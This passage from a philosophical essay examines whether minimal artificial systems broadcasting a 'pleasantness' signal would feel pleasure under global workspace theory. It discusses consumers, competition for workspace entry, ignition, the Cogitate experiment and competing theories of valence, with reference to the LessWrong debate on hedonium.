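A theorist could avoid the search for X by requiring everything that the human workspace has. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention neurofunctionalism, which the philosopher Rosa Cao has defended. On this view, the functions that go with human thought are so rich that only a human brain can carry them out. No small network could meet this condition, and designs A to E would fall far short of it, so the argument does not work against this view.

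A theory that required specific human anatomical features would cover almost nothing except people. Doerig and colleagues require a theory to specify which other systems are conscious, or to include a strong argument that only humans are. They compare the problem to explaining a word processor by describing how it runs on Windows. Even a complete description would not explain what makes something a word processor or which other computers could run one. They also show a brain scan of a person with greatly reduced brain volume who lives a normal life and has no cognitive problems. If someone can be fully conscious with so little of the usual anatomy, it is hard to say which anatomical features a theorist should require.

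Doerig and colleagues think that several theories have one of these two problems, depending on how the mechanism is defined. If a theorist defines it simply enough to recognize anywhere, a tiny network will have it. If she describes it as a complex process known only from human brains, nobody can tell which other systems have it. For example, a "higher-order thought" might be any second stage of processing, which a short computer program could include, or it might be thinking in the everyday sense, which is hard to identify outside humans.

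They do not place global workspace theory in this group, because they take its mechanism to be clear and general. But workspace theorists who want to exclude Design D while including dogs need a description of the workspace that is coarse enough to include dogs but detailed enough to exclude Design D. This is the specificity problem again. The small network argument adds a reason not to choose the coarsest description, but it doesn't establish that the right one is as detailed as a description of the human brain.

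### Giving up the theory

Someone who is sure that no tiny system feels anything might conclude that global workspace theory is false. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the same objection applies to most theories that explain consciousness by function, because the functions they pick out are simple enough for a small system to perform. They add that these theories would be worse if they picked out more complex functions, because simplicity is a virtue in a theory. Herzog and colleagues do not recommend giving up on current theories. They think science can explain consciousness, and they offer their argument as a benchmark that any model should meet.

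A more limited response gives up only the ambitious reading. The theory would then not apply to a five-unit network, so the network would not be a counterexample, but one could no longer use the theory to dismiss Design A.

The third premise may also deserve less confidence than it usually gets. Albantakis describes a worry, going back to Leibniz, that if a system's physical workings fully explain its behavior, there seems to be nothing left for consciousness to do. But a complete description of every event in a human brain would not show that the person felt nothing, so being able to see everything that happens in a five-unit system does not show that it lacks experience. Muehlhauser's unease about programs he cannot trace suggests that part of our confidence that small systems feel nothing comes from understanding how they work. It is still very hard to believe that five units enjoy anything,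 and a theory that implies they do needs stronger support than global workspace theory has outside the human case.

### What consumers cost

*Hedonium is AI Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for turning the universe into the "densest possible packing of positive valence". A designer with this aim will want to know how much including consumer systems reduces that density.

If the component that produces the signal uses 1 unit of resources and each of *n* consumers uses *c* units, a complete system uses 1 + *nc* units. A fixed amount of resources therefore supports 1/(1 + *nc*) as many complete systems as signal-producing components alone. The table shows how many complete systems 1,000 units support.

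| Number of consumers | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Design A) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 (Design C) | 909 | 500 | 90 |
| 3 (Design D) | 769 | 250 | 32 |
| 30 | 250 | 32 | 3 |

The resources each consumer uses, *c*, matter as much as the number of consumers, *n*, because only the product *nc* enters the formula. Thirty consumers that use 0.1 each need the same total as three that use 1 each. In the five-unit version of Design D, each consumer is about as simple as the unit that produces the signal, so *c* is about 1. If the workspace unit also uses 1, a complete system uses 5 and the budget is enough for 200 systems. A memory that could recognize a café would need far more resources.

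A stronger signal could spread the resources used by consumers over more pleasure, but the theory gives no rule for how pleasure increases with signal strength. Suppose a signal of strength *s* gives *s* units of pleasure and uses *s* units of resources, and each of *n* consumers uses *c* units. The system then gives *s*/(*s* + *nc*) units of pleasure per unit of resources. With three consumers using 10 units each, this is about 0.03 at strength 1 and about 0.77 at strength 100. In the neural version of the theory, however, a content either ignites or does not, so strength beyond what ignition needs might add no pleasure.

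A design could also spread the resources it needs by sharing consumers among signals. Bostrom's pleasure-maximizing AI might let many minds use the same machinery. A hundred signals of strength 1 sharing three consumers would give the same 0.77 if each signal counted separately. They probably would not, because a hundred copies of one signal in a single workspace seem to be one content with a hundred sources, and so one pleasure.

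*Hedonium's semantic problem* (Armstrong, 2015) argues that copying a description of a happy state across the universe might not create happiness. A LessWrong commenter replied that requiring a minimum complexity for pleasure would not prevent hedonium, but would only limit how densely pleasure could be packed into the universe. The formula is consistent with this, since 1/(1 + *nc*) gets smaller as the requirement grows but never reaches zero. If pleasure needed a system that used a million times the resources of the bare signal, enough resources for a trillion signals would still support a million systems that felt pleasure.

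The two disagreed about where the minimum lies. The commenter saw no obvious reason for it to be as high as the human level and thought an animal-level intelligence could probably be just as happy. Armstrong put it above the human level because he thought a mind also needs sufficiently complex interaction with its environment. The designer would then have to provide part of that environment as well as a brain.

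Another commenter suggested an upper limit on the resources needed to produce pleasure. One could fill the universe with people, or perhaps only human brains, whose pleasure centers are constantly and directly stimulated. This should produce a great deal of pleasure, so a computer should not need anything richer. Armstrong asked how such people would still be human if they never used their memories. He suggested that if those parts of their brains could be removed without changing anything, they would be no different from people who had already lost them. A defender of availability would disagree, because unused memories can still be ready for use. This disagreement affects whether the designer can leave out consumers that never do anything.

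A designer who is certain that a signal needs consumers to be felt should include them however many resources they use, because to a hedonist one system that feels something is worth more than a thousand that feel nothing. An uncertain designer has to compare probabilities. If *p*₀ is the probability that a bare signal is felt, *pₙ* the probability that a signal with *n* consumers is felt, and *c* the resources each consumer uses relative to the bare signal, she should include the consumers when *pₙ*/*p*₀ is greater than 1 + *nc*. This assumes that there is a fact about whether a signal is felt. Suppose she gives the signal in Design A a 1 percent chance of being felt and the signal in Design D a 20 percent chance. The ratio is 20, so she should choose Design D if *c* is 1, when the threshold is 4, and Design A if *c* is 10, when it is 31.

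## Competition for entry to the workspace

The estimates so far of what each design requires leave out competing signals. Design E needs an extra unit to produce its temperature reading, and it loses pleasure whenever that reading wins entry to the workspace. Design D avoids both drawbacks, so a designer needs to know whether a pleasantness signal must compete for entry in order to be felt.

Workspace theorists usually describe entry to the workspace in terms of limited capacity, selection and ignition, often together, but a system can have any of these without the others. Limited capacity means that the workspace can hold only so much at a time. Selection means that some process lets certain contents in at the expense of others. Ignition means that a content enters suddenly and then sustains itself. A lift that holds eight people has limited capacity even when one person rides alone, so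 limited capacity does not guarantee competition. A light switch that stays on after the finger has left it has a crude form of ignition without selection.

### Who requires what

| Source | Limited capacity | Selection among rivals | Ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehaene and Naccache | Expected in brains, which attend to one representation at a time | Yes | Expected in brains |
| Butlin and colleagues | Yes, less than the combined capacity of the modules | Yes, partly steered by what is already in the workspace | Not mentioned |
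| VanRullen and Kanai | Not mentioned | Yes, attention ranks competing inputs | Not mentioned |
| Juliani and colleagues | Not mentioned | Yes, selective attention over the modules | No particular kind |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | No fixed limit, but there must be a bottleneck | Yes | No |

Selection is the only feature that appears in every row. Dehaene and Naccache treat limited capacity and ignition as signatures of conscious access, which researchers can measure in the brain when someone becomes conscious of something, but include neither among their conditions for a conscious machine. They looked for ignition in the language model Claude and at first thought nobody had demonstrated it there. They proposed testing whether a model's workspace switches on abruptly by showing it the same image at increasing levels of contrast. Later analyses found that the model's early layers represent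 ambiguous evidence as ambiguous, while the workspace in its later layers quickly settles on one interpretation.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini leave ignition out because they doubt that coherent action or efficient information processing depends on such abrupt neural activation. An engineer could build a bottleneck another way. They acknowledge that a theorist who wants a conscious machine to resemble the brain more closely might insist on ignition.

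### Rivalry, the attentional blink and masking

In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different picture, and the person's experience switches back and forth between the two. Brain activity that follows these switches might reflect the person's decision about what to report. Dehaene's slides for a Collège de France (2026) lecture describe a 2022 experiment by Kapoor and colleagues that avoids this problem by inferring what monkeys perceived from their involuntary eye movements. The researchers showed the monkeys conflicting upward and downward motion. Prefrontal neurons that code for upward or downward motion switched on and off with the animal's perception, whether or not the display had changed.

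This is good evidence that the prefrontal cortex registers the winner, but weaker evidence that the contest takes place there, because the visual cortex might settle it and pass on the result. If so, a system could select among rivals without the workspace doing the selecting.

In the attentional blink, stimuli that come one after the other compete. When researchers flash two targets in quick succession, people who attend to the first often fail to see the second, but people who ignore the first see it perfectly well. According to Mashour and colleagues, the first 200 milliseconds of brain activity can be fully intact for a stimulus missed through inattention, so the loss must happen later. *Answering questions about consciousness by modeling perception as covert behavior* summarizes the workspace explanation, which is that a person must consciously see a target to respond to it flexibly,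 and consciousness is a limited resource that the first target is already using. The same bottleneck would explain why someone who is busy with one decision may perceive the next stimulus hundreds of milliseconds late.

Most of the evidence for ignition comes from experiments with masked or very faint stimuli. About 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus appears, brain activity on trials where people see it diverges sharply from activity on trials where they miss it. Mashour and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Noel and colleagues that tested three proposed signatures of conscious access with sights, sounds and combinations of the two. Only sudden late ignition was clearly present for all three kinds of stimulus. Unseen stimuli can leave traces that last more than a second, but these fade gradually. Dehaene and Naccache add that when a stimulus is exactly at the threshold, the responses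 to it can fall into two separate groups across trials.

### The Cogitate experiment

Supporters of a theory tend to choose methods that suit it. To get around this, the Cogitate Consortium brought together proponents of global workspace theory, including Dehaene, proponents of integrated information theory, and researchers committed to neither. They agreed on the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing before anyone collected data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

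The researchers tested 256 people: 120 with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), 102 with magnetoencephalography (which measures the brain's magnetic fields) and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Participants saw one clearly visible face, object, letter or meaningless letter-like shape at a time, for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. In each block of trials they watched for two particular targets, such as one face and one object, so the other two categories were irrelevant to their task.

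Global workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would ignite briefly about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after an image appeared, and again after it disappeared, when the blank screen replaced it in the workspace. Between the two bursts, the brain would store the content without sustained activity.

The electrodes gave the most direct test. Of 655 electrodes in the relevant prefrontal areas, 99 picked up a response to the appearance of any image, and another 24 picked up a response that depended on the image's category. None showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the image appeared and one when it disappeared. The same analysis could detect this pattern, since it found it at 10 electrodes in the visual areas. When the researchers dropped the restrictions on timing, they found one prefrontal electrode with both responses, but these came after only 0.15 seconds. Prefrontal activity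 also carried less information about what people saw than the theory's proponents had expected. From the electrode recordings, a computer could distinguish faces from objects with about 70 percent accuracy, but it could not tell which way a face was pointing.

Integrated information theory did not do well either. Its proponents had predicted sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex for as long as an image was visible, but the researchers did not find it.

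Defenders of the workspace theory replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*. They point out that the prefrontal cortex did ignite when an image appeared, regardless of the image's duration or relevance to the task. They also argue that a study using only clearly visible images could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

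Both points are correct, and the first is a success for the theory, since participants didn't have to do anything with the irrelevant images. But the reply describes the predicted window as 200 to 800 milliseconds, much wider than the one agreed in advance. The missing second ignition is also hard to set aside, because a person looking at a blank screen has a different experience from a person looking at a face. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* adds that insensitive measurements cannot explain the null result, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the images appeared. Either the brain can update the workspace without ignition, or something other than the prefrontal workspace tracks such changes.

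The experiment provides little evidence about selection, since the images never had to compete with each other. The researchers also could not record individual neurons. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published a *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in monkeys and mice, where individual neurons are easier to record.

### A small model of ignition

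Even if ignition always accompanied conscious perception in people, it could be easy to build into a machine that has nothing else in common with them. Consider one unit whose activity *x* lies between 0 and 1 and changes at the rate

*x*′ = −*x* + H(*wx* + *I* − *t*).

Here *I* is the external input, *w* is the strength of the unit's connection to itself, and *t* is a threshold. H is 0 when the quantity in brackets is negative and 1 when it is positive. The activity decays towards 0 when H is 0 and climbs towards 1 when H is 1.

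Let *w* = 2 and *t* = 1. With no input and no activity, the quantity in brackets is −1, so the unit stays off. An input of 1.5 raises it to 0.5, and the activity starts to climb. *x* reaches 0.5 after about 0.69 units of time (the natural logarithm of 2). Beyond that point, 2*x* alone exceeds the threshold, so the unit continues to full activity even if the input stops. If the input stops sooner, the activity dies away, rather like the response to a masked stimulus.

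Now add a second unit of the same kind, with activity *y* and input *J*. Each unit inhibits the other with strength *b* = 2, so the second one follows

*y*′ = −*y* + H(*wy* + *J* − *t* − *bx*).

If the first unit is fully active and its input has ended, then *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 at the start, so the quantity in brackets is *J* − 1 − 2. The rival's input must therefore exceed 3 to have any effect, whereas an input just above 1 would be enough if the first unit were off. The rival's input must also last longer. The first unit begins to fade when *y* passes 0.5, but the rival can keep itself going only when *y* exceeds *x* by more than 0.5, which takes about 1.79 units of time.

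| Input | Duration | First unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Any | Off | Nothing happens |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Off | Activity reaches 0.39, then fades |
| 1.5 | 1 | Off | The unit switches on and stays on |
| 2.5 | Any | On | The rival stays off |
| 3.5 | 1 | On | Both units fade |
| 3.5 | 2 | On | The rival replaces the first unit |

The model is far simpler than a brain, but the simulations behind the neural theory rely on the same principle. Mashour and colleagues cite a 2018 model of the macaque cortex by Joglekar and colleagues, built largely independently of the theory, in which two-way connections between areas produced ignition.

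In the one-unit version, ignition needs neither rivals nor consumers. If an engineer gave Design A a connection to itself, its pleasantness signal would switch on abruptly and persist. On global workspace theory, ignition alone would still not make Design A conscious, because nothing could use the signal.

Mashour and colleagues might object that a single latching unit does not ignite, because on their definition ignition also silences the other workspace neurons and is the means by which the brain broadcasts. Design A could not ignite on that definition, but only because the definition already includes rivals and receivers. The persistent activity that the model captures would then add nothing to the theory's other conditions.

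Ignition may not need a stimulus either. According to Mashour and colleagues, it can occur spontaneously in a resting brain because workspace neurons are never quite silent. With enough random noise added to the model, the unit would sometimes switch on without input.

### A workspace with ten thousand places

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue against a capacity limit mainly by imagining a person who stays conscious when her working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand. They add that an arbitrarily large workspace could still share information efficiently and direct attention, so the usual reasons for wanting a workspace do not require it to be small.

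The case works against anyone who thinks that consciousness requires a workspace of about human size, but Dehaene and Naccache do not seem to think so. The study of Claude estimated that its workspace held about 25 concepts at a time, compared with three or four items in human working memory, and Dehaene and Naccache did not conclude that this was too many for a workspace. They suspected that some of the concepts were aspects of a single object or scene, and further analyses found about six coherent ideas in total.

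Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini direct this objection at Butlin and colleagues, but it is weaker against Butlin and colleagues' condition, which requires only that the workspace hold less than the modules that feed it hold in total. If the person's modules produce 50,000 items, a workspace with 10,000 places still excludes 40,000 of them, so it has limited capacity in the sense that Butlin and colleagues intended.

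To test the relative condition, we have to enlarge her workspace until it has 50,000 places and excludes nothing. If growing from seven places to ten thousand made her more conscious, it is hard to see why admitting the last excluded item would make her unconscious. But this result is awkward for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, whose own conditions include an information bottleneck. They doubt that existing language agents are conscious partly because everything the agents process ends up in one central store, with no bottleneck leading into it. The woman's workspace would also have no bottleneck once it had 50,000 places.

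They could answer that a workspace that admits everything would be incoherent. For instance, it would contain both pictures in binocular rivalry and every possible meaning of an ambiguous word. This might well make her experience chaotic, but she would still have experience. Their intuitions about coherence are also among their weaker ones. The case therefore gives some reason to doubt that consciousness needs a bottleneck of any size, though judgments about a mind so unlike ours deserve little confidence.

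For the designer, the relative condition matters more than the absolute one. Design D's workspace can hold one content and its modules supply only one, so it fails the condition set by Butlin and colleagues, which requires the workspace to hold less than the modules supply. The workspace cannot be made any smaller. Design E passes because its modules supply two contents and only one fits in the workspace.

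### Whether a rival must exist

*Apophatic science*, an article on computer models of consciousness, quotes Dehaene's statement that we call conscious whichever representation "wins the competition for access to this mental arena". The pleasantness in Design D enters the workspace unopposed, so it would be odd to say that it wins a competition. Whether it can still count as conscious under Dehaene's statement depends on whether a rival must be competing now, must be able to compete, or need only have competed once.

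Evidence from humans cannot settle whether competition is necessary, because the human workspace always has several candidates for entry. Someone lying in a dark, silent room still has an itch, a heartbeat and stray thoughts. In binocular rivalry, where each eye is shown a different picture, closing one eye removes one picture and the person keeps seeing the other, but many other things still compete with it.

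Requiring a rival at every moment has a strange consequence. Suppose the temperature unit in Design E fails for a minute while pleasantness occupies the workspace. The consumers go on using the pleasantness exactly as before, but on this reading the pleasure would stop for that minute because the temperature signal, which was already losing the competition, had dropped out.

Perhaps, then, competition requires only a possible rival. In a rigged version of Design E, the designer has made sure that pleasantness always wins. The pleasantness unit is already active, and the temperature unit needs an input above 3 to enter the workspace, but its input can never exceed 2. If the temperature unit's input stays at 1, its quantity in brackets is 1 − 1 − 2 = −2, so it remains silent and sends no inhibition back. The pleasantness unit then behaves exactly as it does in Design D.

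The designer now raises the limit on the temperature input from 2 to 4, but the input remains at 1. A rival can now win, although nothing that happens in the system has changed. If a possible rival were what Design D lacked, this adjustment could start a feeling of pleasure. That is as hard to accept as the idea that disabling an idle consumer could end one. Someone who accepts the second idea because they think unused abilities matter could consistently accept the first, but someone who thinks every conscious state must involve some present activity could not.

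Another option is to count rivals that have no chance of winning. The rigged system would then qualify and Design D would not, but a designer could meet the requirement by adding a dummy rival. Adding one to the five-unit version of Design D would reduce the number of systems that 1,000 units could support from 200 to 166, and the pleasantness would never have to leave the workspace. It is difficult to believe that adding a sixth unit with no effect on the other five could make them feel something.

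Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own proposal includes a partly rigged competition. Their language agent has a function that picks 50 representations as candidates for the workspace. It always includes the ten most salient perceptions, so beliefs, desires and plans can fill only the other 40 places. Perceptions still compete with one another for the ten reserved places. But a designer could similarly build a workspace with one place reserved for pleasantness and another for which a temperature reading and a voltage reading compete. This system would have a bottleneck and real competition, yet pleasantness would always enter. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require modules to produce representations that compete for entry, but they don't specify whether a particular representation must have faced competition to be conscious.

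The remaining possibility is that the pleasantness need only have won once. It could, for example, beat a temperature reading on the first day, before an engineer permanently disconnects the temperature unit. This fits the coffee drinker, whose taste of coffee had to wait for the news article to end. If everything else in her mind then stopped, we would not expect the taste to vanish. But the requirement makes consciousness depend on history, since two copies of Design D could be physically identical and only the one that had once contained a defeated rival would feel anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject a similar requirement, that a workspace must have undergone training, by imagining a machine that instantly assembles an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate would be conscious even though its brain had never been trained. The same example counts against requiring a past competition,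 because the duplicate's brain would not have had one.

None of these readings gives a good reason to think that a content needs a rival to be felt. The experiments on rivalry, the attentional blink and masking compare contents that entered the workspace with contents that did not, in brains that always have too much to process. They support the view that selection determines *which* contents become conscious. This view counts against Design D only if a content that would be conscious after winning a competition is unconscious when it has no competitors, and no experiment has tested that.

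Still, every list in the table includes selection, so a designer who gives the lists some weight may want to add a rival as a precaution. A dummy rival makes the five-unit system a fifth larger, so it is worth adding if it raises the probability that the system feels pleasure by more than a fifth, for instance from 20 percent to more than 24 percent. A genuine rival has to raise the probability further, because it sometimes wins. If the temperature reading occupied the workspace a tenth of the time, the probability would have to rise from 20 percent to about 27 percent before Design E became the better choice.

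## What makes a broadcast signal one of pleasure

Whether a rival is worth adding depends on whether the signal it competes with is one of pleasure. So far, the signals in the five designs have been pleasant only because we called them that. Suppose the unit in Design A can hold either +1 or −1, and the manual lists +1 as pleasant and −1 as unpleasant. An engineer misreads the manual and fills a galaxy with units that hold −1. According to the manual, these units are suffering, but it is hard to find anything about them that makes them worse than the ones he meant to build.

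### The sign argument

This difficulty suggests an argument, devised for this discussion, about Designs A and B:

1. If +1 is the pleasant value and −1 the unpleasant one, something must make it so.
2. The designer's labels cannot make it so, because they have no effect on the system.
3. Inside the system, only a difference in how some part treats the two values could make it so.
4. No part of Design A or Design B treats the two values differently.

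Design A has no part that reads the signal, and the stores in Design B copy whatever reaches them, so nothing inside either design makes +1 the pleasant value. Something outside the system, such as its history, could still make the signal pleasant.

The numbers +1 and −1 are only a convenience. They suggest that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension, a view that *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, holds instead that the brain represents pleasure and pain on two separate scales, which people can compare, and processes them in largely distinct networks. If he is right, we should picture two wires instead of two numbers, and ask what makes one of them the pleasure wire.

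Adding consumers helps only if at least one of them treats the two values differently. In the five-unit version of Design D, the attention unit amplifies the signal when the evaluation is positive. The table shows what happens when an engineer reverses every sign, and when the engineer also rewrites the attention unit to amplify the signal when the evaluation is negative.

| | Original | Signs reversed | Signs and attention rule reversed |
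|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 8 | −8 | −8 |
| Earlier average | 6 | −6 | −6 |
| New average | 6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 |
| Evaluation | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Does attention amplify the signal? | Yes | No | Yes |

Memory and evaluation work the same way in all three columns, so neither gives the signal a direction. Only the attention unit reacts to the reversal. Once the engineer also reverses that unit's rule, the system behaves as it did before, and the minus signs are just a different notation.

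The attention unit distinguishes the two values, but not necessarily as pleasure and displeasure. Carruthers points out that bad things attract attention as well as good ones, since both are worth knowing about. People stare at a gruesome accident and say they couldn't help looking because it was so horrible. A unit that amplifies a signal and keeps the system focused on it could therefore be part of a model of toothache. Design D needs a consumer that treats its signal as good, and theories of valence disagree about what that involves.

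### What the receivers can do

Consumer semantics is the idea that a state's content depends partly on what its receivers can do with it. Carruthers relied on this idea in his earlier theory of consciousness. On this view, if a faculty that can think about experiences receives a perception of green, the perception comes to represent *seeming* green as well as green.

Consumer semantics supports the sign argument, because on this view a signal that nothing can use has no meaning, pleasant or otherwise. It also implies that an engineer could turn pleasure into displeasure by replacing an idle consumer that would prolong the signal with an idle one that would shorten it.

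A consumer that prolongs a signal may not be enough for pleasure either. The fifth unit in the small pleasure system keeps the power on while the signal is pleasant, which looks like what people do with pleasure. But Carruthers cites research in which animals and people pursue things they do not enjoy, and enjoy things, such as a sugar solution, that they have no motivation to seek. So the fifth unit might equally model craving. Carruthers explains these cases by separating the urge to act from valence. An often automatic process appraises the value of whatever an animal encounters, producing both the urge and the valence. *Pleasure and Desire*, a blog post that draws on his 2024 book *Human Motives*, adds that decision-making uses the valence, whereas the urge affects decisions mainly because resisting it is unpleasant.

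In *On Valence*, Carruthers lists three jobs that valence does:

- People imagine the outcomes of different actions and usually choose the one that feels best.
- When an outcome is more pleasant than expected, the brain raises the value it assigns to outcomes of that kind, and when it is less pleasant, the brain lowers it.
- Positive and negative valence bias perception and attract attention.

How a signal is used in choosing and learning determines which of its values count as good and which as bad. Suppose a hungry person expects a pleasantness of 5 from an apple and 1 from a glass of water, and so picks the apple. If we reversed the signs and she picked the lowest number, she would still pick the apple. The rule she uses to choose gives the numbers their direction. By this standard, Design D lacks a consumer that chooses between options or learns from outcomes. One more unit might be enough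 to do the choosing, but the designer would also have to provide options to choose between.

Such a consumer would not have to receive the signal from the workspace. Carruthers reports that people can learn to like or dislike things from stimuli they never consciously perceive, and concludes that valence can be unconscious. A learning unit wired directly to the source of the signal could therefore make the signal positive without making it felt. Because broadcast might also make a signal felt without making it pleasant, a designer has to make the signal both positive and felt, although one consumer might do both.

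### Where the signal came from

One branch of consumer semantics, teleosemantics, adds a historical condition. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier hearts in existence. Similarly, a signal represents whatever it had to carry information about to acquire its present role. On this view, pleasantness represents value because signals that tracked what was good for an animal led to useful choices. Natural selection fixed some evaluations, such as that eating when hungry is good and damaging tissue is bad, and learning adds others. For example, someone who vomits after eating chicken salad may find chicken repulsive for weeks.

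The +1 in Design A has no such history. The signal is +1 because the designer chose that value, and she could have chosen −1. She could try to give it a history by copying the circuit that signals pleasure in the coffee drinker's brain. That circuit evolved to signal value, but no other system would use the copy to determine whether coffee is good, and it is unclear whether a function survives the removal of everything it served.

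An origin account also makes pleasure depend on past facts that make no difference to a system's present state. Suppose two physically identical machines choose, learn and report in the same way, but one was produced by a long process of selection and the other came together by accident. On this account, only the first feels pleasure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example of an instantly assembled duplicate of a person counts against this, since it is hard to believe that the duplicate would get no pleasure from its first cup of coffee. Origin may still help explain how a pleasure signal came to have its role, even if the role itself makes the signal pleasant.

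### An intrinsic feel

Some philosophers deny that only a difference in treatment could make +1 the pleasant value. Massin's *On pleasures* quotes C. D. Broad, who defined a pleasure as any mental event with "the pleasant form of hedonic tone". If this tone is a quality of the event itself, the signal in Design A could have it without affecting anything.

It is not obvious that all pleasures share such a quality. Massin's examples of pleasures include getting into a hot bath, winning at chess, scratching an itch and humiliating an enemy. Emotion Researcher's *Valence* attributes to Ben Bramble the view that all pleasant experiences are pleasant in the same way, and jokingly asks anyone who gets the same pleasure from flowers as from an orgasm where they buy their flowers. But it also gives reasons to think that valence may be a single natural kind, including that valence seems to have a general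 basis in the brain.

If pleasantness were an intrinsic feel, completely separate from what it does, it would also be useless as a guide to design. A wiring diagram would not show whether a unit had the pleasant quality, the unpleasant one or neither. Two systems could even have identical wiring and opposite feelings. Anyone who holds this view has to accept that a person with reversed feelings could seek out agony and sincerely recommend it to friends.

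Carruthers (2018), in *Valence and Value*, found his own view, that valence represents value, more plausible than the intrinsic account. His view also fits better with global workspace theory, because on that theory broadcasting makes a *content* conscious. A quality of the first unit itself, rather than of what it represents, would not reach the consumers.

Massin proposes that a pleasure is a mental episode that is good in itself for the person who has it. This may be true, but to apply it to Design A, a designer would need to know whether the signal is good for the unit. She hoped to learn that by asking whether the signal is pleasant.

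### A description of value or a command

Carruthers and his main opponents agree that valence has some kind of content. He defends evaluativism, the view that a pleasant state represents something as good, meaning roughly that it contributes to survival and reproduction. The representation does not require a concept of goodness. He compares this kind of representation to the rough sense of number that lets people see that one crowd is larger than another without counting.

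Imperativists hold that the content of pleasantness is more like a command. In Manolo Martínez's version, the pleasure of eating an apple has roughly the content "Get more of this apple!" In Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward's reflexive version, the content is "More of me!", where "me" is the experience itself. Barlassina (2020) argues in *Beyond good and bad* that the reflexive version does better than evaluativism by Carruthers's own standards.

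The reflexive version looks promising for Design A, since a command that refers only to itself needs no apple, but Design A's signal commands nothing on the approach Martínez and Barlassina (2026) take in *The informational profile of valence*. They base their case for commands on the relation between a sender and a receiver. A state is descriptive to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about the world, and imperative to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about behavior. Perceiving a tree is a good guide to what is in front of someone and a poor guide to what they will do next, while the reverse is true of an instruction to the hand muscles. Design A has no behavior, so its signal cannot reduce uncertainty about behavior.

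They apply the test to a 1976 study by Mower, in which people whose bodies were too cold or too warm rated the pleasantness of low, medium and high external temperatures. Warmth was pleasant to people who were cold and unpleasant to people who were hot. Because any rating could occur at any external temperature, the ratings carried almost no information about the temperature of the skin or the body alone. But thermal comfort strongly influences whether people move, dress or turn up the heating.

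Carruthers could reply that pleasantness represents the value of the two temperatures in combination. Martínez and Barlassina object that this property is an odd disjunction, either cold outside and hot inside or hot outside and cold inside. The objection is weak, because in both cases the stimulus simply brings the body closer to the temperature it needs. An animal has good reason to track this, so the study does not rule out evaluativism.

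Carruthers's argument from brain studies is not decisive either. He says that if valence were a command, it would appear in areas that plan movement or maintain goals, but studies mostly find it in the orbitofrontal cortex and deeper structures. Martínez and Barlassina reply that "get more of this" specifies neither a movement nor an intention. An exhausted marathon runner may have an experience that commands her to stop, yet not intend to stop.

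This dispute affects what a designer would have to add to the small pleasure system. An imperativist might accept the unit that keeps the power on, since its signal makes the system do what prolongs the signal. For an evaluativist, the strength of 8 would have to indicate something good, but nothing in or around the system corresponds to that number. To satisfy the evaluativist, the designer would have to connect the signal to something that really is good or bad for the system, such as whether it is about to overheat. Neither account supports Design A.

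### Armstrong's semantic problem

Armstrong raised a similar problem for hedonium in 2015. He imagines a program with a counter called "My_happiness", set to its maximum, that keeps repeating "I have ultimate happiness!" If these words made the program happy, a universe full of copies would go from the happiest possible to the most painful possible when English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", even though the program hadn't changed. So the words don't make the program happy, just as writing "+1" in a manual doesn't make anything happy.

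He traces the problem to symbols that don't correspond to anything. He compares processes that carry out the same computations as Napoleon's brain, including a brain that forms by chance and goes through the same states. He says Napoleon's symbols mean something because they match a real battle and help Napoleon predict it. The chance brain's symbols match nothing around it, and we connect them with Napoleon only because we have heard of him.

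Armstrong suggests three ways to check whether a system's symbols have a meaning:

- The system makes reasonably good predictions. It should expect that someone will die in a battle, for example, and not that the battle will wear a dress.
- The symbols relate to one another in such a complicated way that only one interpretation is sensible.
- They behave as the concepts would, in ways the programmers did not deliberately build in.

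He applies these checks to the parts of a happy state. If happiness involves building on a happy memory, the program must actually store, retrieve and use memories. A memory module that never runs is not enough, because someone could change its contents, and so what the program means, without affecting anything the program does. If happiness involves expecting more happiness, the program must sometimes be surprised. Identical copies running forever would always be right or always be wrong, so what they do would not count as expecting. By this standard, the running average in Design D is not much of a memory, and it is a poor expectation because the signal it tracks never changes. Whether such a signal carries any information is a separate question.

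Armstrong sets the minimum size of hedonium so high because of these demands. He would probably not object to a universe of varied, richly interacting agents who are as happy as possible, but he doubts that "hedonium" is a good name for it.

One reader on LessWrong, where the essay appeared, objected that Armstrong conflates the question of what gives symbols meaning with the question of what it takes to feel pleasure. The reader cited the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who counts a representation as conscious if, among other things, it is available to the whole system for attention, thought and action. This criterion is close to global workspace theory and does not require the representation to be true.

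This reply answers part of the argument. Someone who dreams of flying can enjoy it, although she is not actually flying. The pleasure needs a working pleasure system, but apparently the accompanying thoughts can be false. A defender of Armstrong could say that the dreamer's concepts got their meaning while she was awake. However, if valence represents value, as Carruthers thinks, then what gives symbols meaning is also part of what makes a state pleasant, so the two questions are not separate.

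Another reader defended the chance brain, arguing that it reasons correctly from the data it seems to have, much as a mathematician reasons about perfect circles although none exist. A third answered that mathematicians study perfect circles to learn about real, slightly imperfect ones. The comparison does not settle much, because even a brain with no connection to the world might enjoy the coffee it wrongly thinks it is drinking.

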